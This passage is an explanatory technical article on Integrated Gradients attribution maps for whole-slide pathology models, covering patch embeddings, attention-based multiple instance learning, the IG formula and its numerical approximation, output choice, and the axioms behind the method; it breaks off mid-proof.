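# Integrated Gradients for image models in pathology: zero baselines, min-max normalisation and the limits of attribution maps

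## How a slide becomes a prediction and a heat map

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number for its share in that output. It measures these shares against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Researchers in computational pathology use IG with networks trained to predict diagnoses, molecular findings and patient outcomes from images of tissue. IG scores the thousands of small squares that make up a digitised tissue slide, usually against a baseline of zeros, and software draws the scores as a coloured map over the tissue. Reading this map correctly takes some knowledge of how the slide was converted into numbers.

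### Gradients and attribution

A trained neural network is a function that turns input numbers into a score through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. For a colour image, the inputs are the red, green and blue values of every pixel. A tumour detector's score might rise with the evidence for tumour.

The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one per input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, the score 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1 equals 5 at *x*₁ = 2, *x*₂ = 1, and its slopes there are 3 and −2. A small increase in the first input therefore raises the score, and a small increase in the second lowers it.

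Attribution instead measures how much of this particular score each input accounts for. *Improving Interpretability for Computer-aided Diagnosis tools on Whole Slide Imaging* (Pirovano, Heuberger and colleagues, 2020) describes attribution methods as those that output, for each input, a value reflecting its contribution to the prediction. In the toy function, the natural attribution is slope times input, which gives 6 and −2. These add up to 4, the difference between the score of 5 and the score of 1 that the function gives when both inputs are zero.

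A network's gradient varies with the input, so the gradient at a given input describes the model's behaviour only near that input. Integrated Gradients (IG) therefore averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The resulting attributions describe one model's prediction for one input, whether or not that prediction is correct.

### From glass slide to embeddings

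A slide holds a thin section of tissue, usually stained with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours much of the rest pink. The protocol paper *From whole-slide image to biomarker prediction* calls slides in this stain the foundation of cancer diagnosis. A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, which generally has around 10 billion pixels, according to Pirovano and colleagues. Training a network directly on images of that size takes a lot of computing power, so researchers usually cut them into smaller pieces.

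*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explanation methods for slide models, uses a typical pipeline. Much of a scan is bare glass, which the team removed with Otsu's method, which picks the brightness threshold that best separates dark pixels from light ones. They cut the remaining tissue into non-overlapping patches of 256 by 256 pixels at 20x magnification and discarded any patch with almost no variation in pixel values. A pixel at that magnification covers half a micrometre, so a patch is 128 micrometres wide. One slide typically yields more than 1,000 patches and frequently more than 10,000, according to *xMIL*, the conference paper by Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues that preceded the benchmark.

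Each patch then goes through an encoder, a large network that converts an image into a vector of numbers called the patch embedding. The benchmark used two encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for UNI*, the first scales the image to 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,536 numbers. The scaled image has about 150,000 colour values, so the embedding is roughly a hundredth of its size. Virchow2 has an embedding dimension of 1,280, according to Paige's *Virchow2* model card. In their own tests, reported in *Virchow2*, Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues (2024) joined two vectors of that length, one summarising the whole patch and one averaging over its parts, because the longer embedding performed better.

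Both encoders learned by self-supervision, from images without diagnoses or other labels, so nobody chose what the entries of an embedding should mean. Broadly, training pulls together the embeddings of altered copies of the same patch, while further terms keep the embeddings of different patches from collapsing onto one another. UNI2 learned from over 200 million patches taken from more than 350,000 slides, and Virchow2 from 3.1 million slides. Newer encoders learn the same way. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) describes H-optimus-1, which has 1.1 billion parameters and learned from over a million slides. The resulting embeddings are compact and work well for many tasks, but no pathologist can read them. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than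 100 studies, note that patch encoders provide reusable embeddings without adding any interpretability.

In most pipelines the encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the rest of the model trains. Researchers can then compute the embeddings once, store them and train on them without processing the pixels again. This saves a great deal of computing, but it also means that most slide maps can explain a prediction only in terms of the embeddings, not the pixels.

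### From many patches to one prediction

A hospital record usually gives one label for the whole slide (tumour or no tumour, a mutation present or absent) and none for individual patches. Multiple instance learning (MIL) trains a model using only these slide-level labels. The model receives all the patches from a slide, together called a bag, and predicts the bag's label. In classical MIL, a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its patches is positive. This suits the search for metastases, where one patch containing tumour is enough to make the slide positive.

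This rule fits other tasks badly. Hense and colleagues give the example of predicting survival, where a slide can contain both a strong immune response, which is evidence of a longer life, and an aggressive growth pattern, which is evidence of a shorter one. They also note that a single patch may be too small to distinguish a benign high-grade adenoma from a malignant adenocarcinoma. They therefore drop the rule and allow any relation between the patches and the label.

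Somewhere the model has to turn thousands of embeddings into one vector for the slide. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced the pooling step from which most later designs descend. Write **h**ₖ for the embedding of patch *k*. A small network first gives each patch a raw score,

*s*ₖ = **w**ᵀ tanh(**V** **h**ₖ),

where the matrix **V** and the vector **w** hold numbers learned in training. The model then converts the raw scores into attention weights that are all positive and sum to 1,

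*a*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

and the slide vector is the weighted average of the embeddings,

**z** = Σₖ *a*ₖ **h**ₖ.

The slide vector has the same length whether the slide has 800 patches or 18,000. With 10,000 patches, the average weight is 0.0001, so a patch with a weight of 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as the average patch.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also benchmark Transformer-based and Mamba-based pooling models. In the Transformer-based models, every patch embedding interacts with every other before pooling. The Mamba-based models process the embeddings as a sequence and then apply attention pooling. In both, a patch's influence depends more on the other patches than it does in plain attention pooling, which makes it harder to divide the prediction among patches.

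Finally, the prediction head, a small network, turns the slide vector into a prediction. For a classification task, such as distinguishing the two main subtypes of non-small-cell lung cancer, it outputs one score per class. For a continuous biomarker, it outputs one number. The benchmark's example is the score for homologous recombination deficiency, a fault in DNA repair that may help to identify patients who would benefit from drugs called PARP inhibitors. The clinical cut-off for that score is 42, and the team trained the model to predict the difference from 42 so that evidence for results above and below the cut-off would have opposite signs.

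To predict survival, the head divides the follow-up period into four intervals and outputs a hazard *h* for each, the probability that the patient dies in that interval after surviving up to it. The probability of surviving past an interval is the product of (1 − *h*) for that interval and all earlier ones. The risk score is minus the sum of the four survival probabilities, so it is negative, and a score closer to zero means a higher risk. If every hazard is 0.5, the survival probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the risk score is about −0.94. If every hazard is 0.1, the score is about −3.10.

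This design is still in everyday use. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, November 2026), for example, uses patches of 256 by 256 pixels at 20x magnification, embeddings of 1,536 numbers and an attention-based MIL model.

### Pixel maps and patch maps

An attribution method can stop at either of two places on the way back from the prediction, and the resulting maps explain different things.

If the network takes an image directly, IG can attribute the prediction to individual pixels. *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes a pixel-level map for a single image of breast tissue. IG gives each pixel a value, shown as white where the pixel contributed positively to the prediction and black where it contributed negatively. Such a map covers the whole computation from colour values to output, and it can in principle separate a nucleus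 from the tissue beside it.

Slide models usually get a patch map instead, for which the inputs are the embeddings. With 10,000 patches and 1,536 entries in each embedding, IG produces more than 15 million attributions, and summing the attributions within each embedding reduces these to 10,000 patch scores. Software then colours each patch's location by its score, often after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, to produce the heat map. The calculation passes back through the prediction head and the pooling model, but not the encoder. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues state that their patch scores explain only these two parts, and that the encoder is needed only for a finer, pixel-level map.

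Continuing the attribution through the encoder is possible but takes a lot of computation, because the encoder has hundreds of millions of parameters and would have to run many times for every patch. Innani and colleagues report that the more exact attribution methods often need hours per slide at full resolution, and they name attribution on embeddings as one way to make the computation manageable.

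Stopping early hides which features within a patch produced its score. Suppose a high-scoring patch contains both a cluster of tumour cells and the edge of a pen mark. The score applies to the whole embedding, which mixes the two, so a pathologist can't tell from the map which one mattered. Qin and colleagues make this criticism of attention maps, which show where the evidence lies but not which tissue features drive the decision, and it applies to any map with one number per patch. They add that even the location can be of little use: when a model calls a colon slide negative for cancer, a map of the supporting regions may highlight the entire slide. Their remedy is to generate altered tissue images and measure how the prediction changes.

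### Other ways to score a patch

IG competes with several other sources of patch scores.

An attention map shows the weights *a*ₖ that the pooling model gave to the patches. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of a patch's embedding by the slope of the score at that entry, as in the toy function above, and adds up the products. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output one layer at a time, dividing the amount at each unit among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions. The "Single" method, from *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), runs the model on a bag containing only one patch and uses the output as that patch's score.

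Attention maps are the most common kind of heat map, largely because the model already computes the attention weights to make its prediction. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of brain and spinal cord tissue examined during surgery, projects these weights back onto the slide. But the weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a patch counts for or against a diagnosis. With a linear head, the simplest case, a patch's contribution is its attention weight times the value the head gives to its embedding. A patch with weight 0.5 and value −2 contributes −1, while a patch with weight 0.1 and value +3 contributes +0.3. The first patch appears five times as bright on the attention map, and a viewer would naturally take it for the stronger evidence in favour of the diagnosis, although it is evidence against. *GCE-MIL* (2026) raises the related objection that training optimises the weights only for classification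 accuracy, not for their quality as evidence.

Single scores each patch alone, so its scores cannot reflect anything that depends on a combination of patches. In the benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, different methods applied to the same model and slide sometimes marked considerably different tissue.

### What researchers want from the maps

One purpose of a heat map is to check the model. Slide models can rely on pen marks, tissue folds, staining differences or the signature of a particular scanner, and a map that highlights these features is a warning. A map can also explain an individual error. Hense and colleagues show a head and neck tumour that a model wrongly classed as negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). Their LRP map shows evidence for infection along the tumour border and a larger area of evidence against it inside the tumour, which explains the wrong prediction.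 A pathologist examined the border and found a raised density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. This is a known but not universal sign of HPV in these tumours. The attention map of the same slide did not explain the negative prediction.

The other purpose is discovery. Some models predict things that pathologists cannot reliably read from a stained slide, such as a gene mutation or the length of survival, and a map of the evidence might help researchers find a tissue pattern that nobody had linked to the outcome before. This use is more demanding because errors in the map are harder to notice. Pathologists know what tumour looks like, so they can notice when a tumour detector's map makes no sense. Researchers looking for an unknown marker have no such knowledge and can mistake a map that misrepresents its model for a finding.

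## How Integrated Gradients is defined and computed

### Saturation

A network's output can depend heavily on an input and still have a slope of zero there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, give an example with a single input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*).

ReLU is a common non-linear step in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *f* rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1. Above *x* = 1, *f* stays at 1 and the slope is 0. Researchers call this flattening saturation.

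For example, a function of one variable might rise from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is 0, so gradient times input gives 0 × 2 = 0, even though the output has risen by 1. IG averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise.

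Large image networks also saturate. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) moved along the straight line from an all-zero image to a photograph and recorded the score for the correct class. On average, the score had completed 90% of its rise after 28% of the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar curve in tests on 100 photographs, with a flat start, a stretch of rapid change and a plateau.

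### The formula

Write *F* for the network's output, *x* for the input and *x*′ for the baseline. The attribution of the *i*-th input number is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The expression *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) is a point on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). At α = 0.5, every number is halfway between its baseline and input values. The fraction with ∂ is the slope of the output at that point with respect to the *i*-th input number. Because α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of these slopes along the line.

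The average slope is a change in output per unit of input, so multiplying it by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, the distance this input value moves from its baseline, gives an amount of output. An input value that equals its baseline therefore gets an attribution of zero, however steep the slope.

With a zero baseline, the formula reduces to the input value times the average gradient along the path. In a slide model, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues scale all the patch embeddings by the same α, so each gradient is computed on the whole scaled bag.

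IG overcomes saturation only if the output changes somewhere along the path. *F*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 2) is zero everywhere between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, so there is no change in output to divide up and the attribution is zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) nonetheless treats this as a failure of IG, because the output starts to rise once the input exceeds 2.

### Why the attributions add up

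Completeness follows from two rules of calculus. Let *g*(α) = *F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) be the output at each point of the path. As α increases, every input number moves at its own constant speed, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes is the sum, over all the inputs, of slope times speed:

*g*′(α) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ.

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. On the right, each term becomes the attribution of one input. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Therefore

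Σᵢ IGᵢ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

Sundararajan and colleagues require *F* to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which the usual networks satisfy despite the kinks in ReLU. The proof works for any baseline and any kind of input, whether pixel values or embedding entries. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) extends the chain rule through the hidden layers to obtain contributions for internal units that add up to the same difference.

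Completeness allows attributions to be expressed as shares of a total. In one of the 2017 examples, a network predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target. Bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score, and unbonded pairs for −3%. Such percentages are shares of the output itself only when the output at the baseline is close to zero, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to look for such a baseline.

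The total does not limit the size of individual attributions, because positive and negative ones can cancel. Miglani and colleagues found this on the plateau. They split each path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its change, so the attributions from the second part had to sum to the remaining 10%. Those attributions largely cancelled in the sum but remained in the map, and their absolute values were on average 2.5 times as large as those from the first part for Inception-v3 and 1.8 times as large for the other two networks.

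The team then removed pixels in order of attribution, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means that the ranking better matches what the output depends on. For Inception-v3, the first part of the path alone scored 0.28, ordinary IG 0.25 and the second part 0.16, and the order was the same for the other networks. IG solves the one-input example perfectly, but in a deep network the flat stretch of the path can add a lot of noise. These networks classified everyday photographs, and a slide model may saturate at a different point or hardly at all. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path to check.

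### Replacing the integral with a sum

For most networks nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software averages the slopes at a limited number of points. The 2017 paper divides the path into *m* equal steps and takes the slope at the end of each:

IGᵢ(*x*) ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*F*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ, with *k* running from 1 to *m*.

The function *F* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ gives a simple example, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The slope with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which equals 3α on the path and averages 1.5, so the exact attribution of *x*₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to *x*₂ is *x*₁, which equals 2α and averages 1, so the attribution of *x*₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to 6, the output at (2, 3).

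Both slopes grow along the path, so sampling at the end of each step overestimates their averages. For *x*₁, the sampled slopes are 3/*m*, 6/*m* and so on up to 3. Their average is 1.5(1 + 1/*m*), which gives an attribution of 3(1 + 1/*m*). The attribution for *x*₂ is the same.

| Steps | Each attribution | Total | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 100% |
| 20 | 3.15 | 6.30 | 5% |
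| 50 | 3.06 | 6.12 | 2% |
| 300 | 3.01 | 6.02 | 0.3% |

The calculation with one step is simply gradient times input, which here assigns twice as much output as there is.

Completeness can be used to test whether *m* is large enough, by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the two within 5% of each other, and they advised developers to check this each time and add steps if the gap was larger. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that the gap equals the numerical error in the summed attributions.

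For a smooth model, that error also has an upper bound. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives the bound as *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖² / 2*m* for each straight segment of a path, where *L* measures how quickly the gradient can change, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the segment's length and *m* is the number of steps. In the example above, *L* is 1 and the squared distance is 13, so the bound is 6.5/*m*, and the actual error is 6/*m*. Doubling the number of steps halves the bound, but doubling the distance to the baseline quadruples it.

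The completeness check can miss errors that cancel. Take *F* = *x*₁² − *x*₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The exact attributions are 1 and −1, and the output is 0 at both ends of the path. A single step, with the gradient taken at the input, gives 2 and −2. Both are twice the correct size, but they still sum to 0, which matches the change in output. Errors can cancel in the same way among the thousands of positive and negative patch scores in a slide map, so it is safer to recompute the map with twice as many steps and see whether it changes.

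The number of steps needed depends on how sharply the model's gradients vary. The 2017 paper used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network that it described as highly non-linear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried 100 to 1,500 steps on language models and settled on 500 for three model families and 1,000 for a fourth. The number can also differ between inputs to the same model. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference texts and 2,048 for the other five. The original range is still used for images. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), for example, takes 50 to 300 steps from a black baseline.

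Integrated Gradients needs fewer steps when the sample points are better placed. The midpoint rule samples the slope at the middle of each step. For *x*₁ × *x*₂ it gives the exact answer with one step, because the slope changes linearly along the path and its middle value is therefore its average. For smooth scores in general, *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that the midpoint rule can reach second-order accuracy, so doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter. The *integrated gradients* documentation for Xplique, a software library for explaining models, describes a trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at both ends of each step.

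Gauss–Legendre integration uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights. With *m* points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2*m* − 1 exactly. Feng and colleagues therefore built a network out of polynomials, and eight points reduced the completeness gap to rounding error. This exactness isn't guaranteed for networks that use ReLU or the softmax step in attention, so for attention-based slide models the integral still has to be approximated and the result checked.

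The completeness check is easy to skip because Captum, the library that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used, returns the completeness gap only on request, according to its reference page, *Integrated Gradients*. The page lists the default as 50 Gauss–Legendre points. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, so a slide with 10,000 patches needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes over all 10,000 embeddings by default. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues consider that LRP requires less computation, but that IG is easier to implement and works with any architecture.

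### Which output to attribute

*F* has to be a single number, and most models have several outputs that could be used. A classifier first computes one unrestricted score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities, *y*_c = exp(*z*_c) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The 2017 paper defines IG for outputs between 0 and 1 and shows softmax scores beside its image maps. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues start from a logit.

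Choosing to attribute the logit or the probability can reverse the ranking of two patches. Suppose a model has two classes, tumour and normal, and both logits are 0 at the baseline. Patch A adds 2 to the tumour logit, and patch B adds 3 to both logits. For the tumour logit, A gets an attribution of 2 and B gets 3, so B is brighter on the map. The probability of tumour depends only on the difference between the logits, which only A changes. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, so A gets an attribution of 0.38 and B gets 0.

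*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) argues for attributing probabilities rather than logits because two networks can make identical predictions and still produce very different logit maps. This can happen because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities.

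Using logits avoids the extra saturation that softmax adds. Softmax multiplies the slope of the class's own logit by *y*(1 − *y*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses logits for this reason. Lerma and Lucas argue that IG is less affected than methods that use only the slope at the input, because it also collects slopes from earlier on the path. Miglani and colleagues suggest that softmax may help, since the small factor can reduce the noisy gradients of the plateau. The experimental evidence favours logits, as methods that integrate gradients did better when they explained logits in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024).

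The evidence on both sides leaves the problem of patch B unsolved. In lung cancer subtyping, a patch can score highly on the logit map for one subtype while supporting the other just as strongly. Attributing the difference between the two logits would avoid this without the extra saturation, and would give patch A a score of 2 and patch B a score of 0. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the probability map of Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, is a weighted sum of differences between the logit map of the chosen class and those of the other classes. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a variant for whole-slide images, attributes a squared difference in logits and takes its baseline from non-tumour tissue. Squaring discards the direction of the difference, so the resulting scores are not comparable with those of an ordinary logit map.

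For regression and survival models, the main risk is misreading the sum of the attributions. For example, if the model trained to predict how far a homologous recombination deficiency score lies from the cut-off of 42 predicts +8 for a slide and −10 for the zero baseline, the attributions sum to 18. This is the difference between the two predictions, and it equals the slide's predicted distance from the cut-off only if the model outputs 0 for the baseline.

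The attributions for a survival risk score also sum to the difference between the slide's score and the baseline's. The benchmark shows a kidney cancer slide with a score of −0.63. If the baseline gave a hazard of 0.5 in every interval, its score would be −0.94 and the attributions would sum to +0.31. That sum would favour higher risk, even though the slide's score is negative.

A map therefore needs a label stating the output and baseline used to compute it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods of this kind, conclude that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

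### The 2017 retinopathy map

In IG's first medical example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye. They used a black image as the baseline. They summed the attributions of each pixel's three colour values and overlaid the result on a greyscale copy of the photograph, with positive attributions in green and negative ones in red.

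The attributions were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. They were positive at the rims and negative in the interiors, so the team concluded that the network focused on lesion boundaries. A map of absolute values would have hidden this pattern, because rim and interior would both have looked important.

The team hoped that such maps would help retina specialists trust the network, decide borderline grades and find ideas for further testing. They supported this with one photograph, on which they had marked the visible lesions for comparison. They did not measure whether changing the highlighted pixels changed the network's grade, or whether the map helped a specialist. Other researchers later examined whether such maps helped in a study with human readers.

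## The axioms and what they establish

An attribution map can look plausible, as the retinopathy map did, and still misrepresent what the network uses. It can also look wrong because the network relies on the wrong features. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to separate faults of the attribution method from faults of the model, and found that none of the experiments they considered could do this. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and records how far the network's score drops. But the altered images are unnatural, so the score may drop only because the network saw nothing like them in training. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object, so a map does poorly if the network also uses the surroundings, such as the leaf beneath a butterfly.

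"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" bases Integrated Gradients on axioms such as completeness, which are properties that an attribution method should have regardless of the network. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom covers every network that meets the proof's conditions, so nobody has to repeat it for each new pathology model.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity (a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. Gradient times input breaks this axiom on a saturated function.

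Guided backpropagation, an older method, breaks it differently. It sends a signal back from the output, much as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but discards negative signals at each ReLU. Consider the network

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)).

The output is 2 at (3, 0) and 1 at (3, 1), so raising *x*₂ lowers the output. The gradient passed back towards *x*₂ is negative, so guided backpropagation discards it and gives *x*₂ an attribution of zero.

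IG satisfies sensitivity (a). If only one feature differs from its baseline value, the other features get zero attribution, so by completeness that feature gets the whole change in output. Completeness alone does not guarantee sensitivity (a). A method that always credited the whole change to *x*₁ would be complete, but it would give *x*₂ nothing even when only *x*₂ had changed. The 2017 paper and the taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey both derive sensitivity (a) from completeness without addressing this problem. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the derivation works for IG but not for attribution methods in general.

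Under sensitivity (b), also known as the dummy axiom, a feature that never affects the output must get zero attribution. IG satisfies this axiom because the gradient for such a feature is zero everywhere. Attention maps violate it. If the weights of a slide model's prediction head were all zero, no patch would affect the output, but the attention weights would still add up to 1 and the map would still have bright patches.

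### Implementation invariance

Two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, however differently their layers are arranged. This is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it by comparing *f* with a second network,

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂)).

*g* differs from *f* only in subtracting the 1 before the inner ReLU instead of after it. The order doesn't affect the output if *x*₁ is at least 1, and both networks output zero if *x*₁ is below 1. They therefore compute the same function, which equals 1 at (3, 1).

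With a baseline of (0, 0), the IG path runs through the points (3α, α). The output stays at zero until α = 0.5, and from there its slopes with respect to the two inputs are 1 and −1. The attributions for both networks are therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5.

DeepLIFT is a faster method that replaces the slope at each ReLU with a ratio, the change in the unit's output between baseline and input divided by the change in the unit's input. In *f*, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, which halves the contributions of 3 and −1, so *x*₁ scores 3/2 and *x*₂ scores −1/2. In *g*, the outer ratio is 1. The inner ReLU receives −1 at the baseline and 2 at the input, and its output goes from 0 to 2, so its ratio is 2/3. *x*₁ therefore scores 3 × 2/3 = 2, and *x*₂ scores −1. The basic rule of LRP gives the same scores when contributions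 are measured as input times weight.

| Method | Attributions for *f* | Attributions for *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

All of these pairs add up to 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem. Gradients don't depend on how the layers are arranged because they obey the chain rule, which ratios of finite changes generally don't.

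Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could produce either arrangement for reasons unrelated to the function the network learns. Two separately trained slide models will rarely compute exactly the same function, so the problem may matter little in practice. However, engineers do create networks with identical functions when they merge a normalisation layer into the layer before it to make a network faster. An LRP map may change after the merge, although the model's predictions stay the same.

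### Linearity and symmetry

Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. If a laboratory averages the outputs of two slide models, and a patch scores 0.4 for one and 0.2 for the other, the patch must score 0.3 for the average. IG is linear because differentiation and integration are linear. The map for a difference between two logits is therefore the difference between their maps, and software that has both maps need not run the model again. Maps of absolute gradients break linearity. The functions *x* and −*x* each get a score of 1, but their sum is zero everywhere and gets 0 rather than the 2 that linearity requires.

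Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in *x*₁ + *x*₂ or *x*₁ × *x*₂. Symmetry preservation requires symmetric features to get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

The same idea applies to whole patches. Plain attention pooling ignores the order of the patches, so IG with a zero baseline gives two patches with identical embeddings the same score. In a Mamba-based model, swapping two patches can change the output, so patches with identical embeddings may get different scores.

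A method breaks symmetry preservation if it always changes the features one at a time in the same order. For the function *x*₁ × *x*₂, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input, raising *x*₁ first leaves the output at 0, and then raising *x*₂ takes it to 1. The method therefore attributes the whole change to *x*₂, although the two features are interchangeable.

### Path methods

Changing the features one at a time and changing them all together are two examples of a path method. Such a method moves from the baseline to the input along some route and credits each small change in output to the features that are moving. Write γ(α) for the position on the route, with γ(0) = *x*′ and γ(1) = *x*. The attribution of feature *i* is

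*A*ᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(γ(α)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] × γ′ᵢ(α) dα,

where γ′ᵢ(α) is the speed at which the feature is moving. On a straight line at constant speed, γ′ᵢ is always *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. Taking that constant outside the integral gives the formula for IG.

The total attribution depends only on the endpoints of the path, but how it is divided among the features depends on the whole path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this for the function *x*₁ × *x*₂ with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) inside a square, where *x*₁ is on the horizontal axis. The attribution of *x*₁ is the area below the path, and the attribution of *x*₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature one half, while the curve *x*₂ = *x*₁² gives *x*₁ one third and *x*₂ two thirds.

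Researchers working with images have tried several other paths. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) mentions paths through versions of an image at different scales and adaptive paths that avoid regions with large gradients. The choice of path affects which of the model's responses count towards the explanation.

### The 2017 case for a unique method

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Together, these claims seem to single out IG.

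The claim about path methods comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants each demand some amount of a service, and the total cost, which is a function of these demands, has to be divided among them. The demands correspond to features, the total cost to the network's output, and each participant's share to a feature's attribution. Friedman (2004) proves in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive cost-sharing methods can be represented as sums of path methods. In another paper, Friedman describes the methods that satisfy the dummy axiom as weighted averages of path methods, possibly infinitely many, so the theorem allows combinations of paths as well as single paths.

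IG's straight-line method was already known in the cost-sharing literature as Aumann–Shapley pricing, which dates from 1974. In that method, all demands grow from zero in proportion, and each participant pays the average marginal cost of their demand along the way. IG applies the same calculation to a network.

The claim about symmetry has a short proof by contradiction. The proof uses a baseline of all zeros, an input of all ones, and a route between them on which no feature ever decreases. On the straight line, all the features are equal throughout. On any other route, some feature, say *x*₁, must at some point exceed another, say *x*₂. On the longest stretch around that point where *x*₁ stays larger, the two features are equal at both ends, with value *a* at the start and *b* at the finish.

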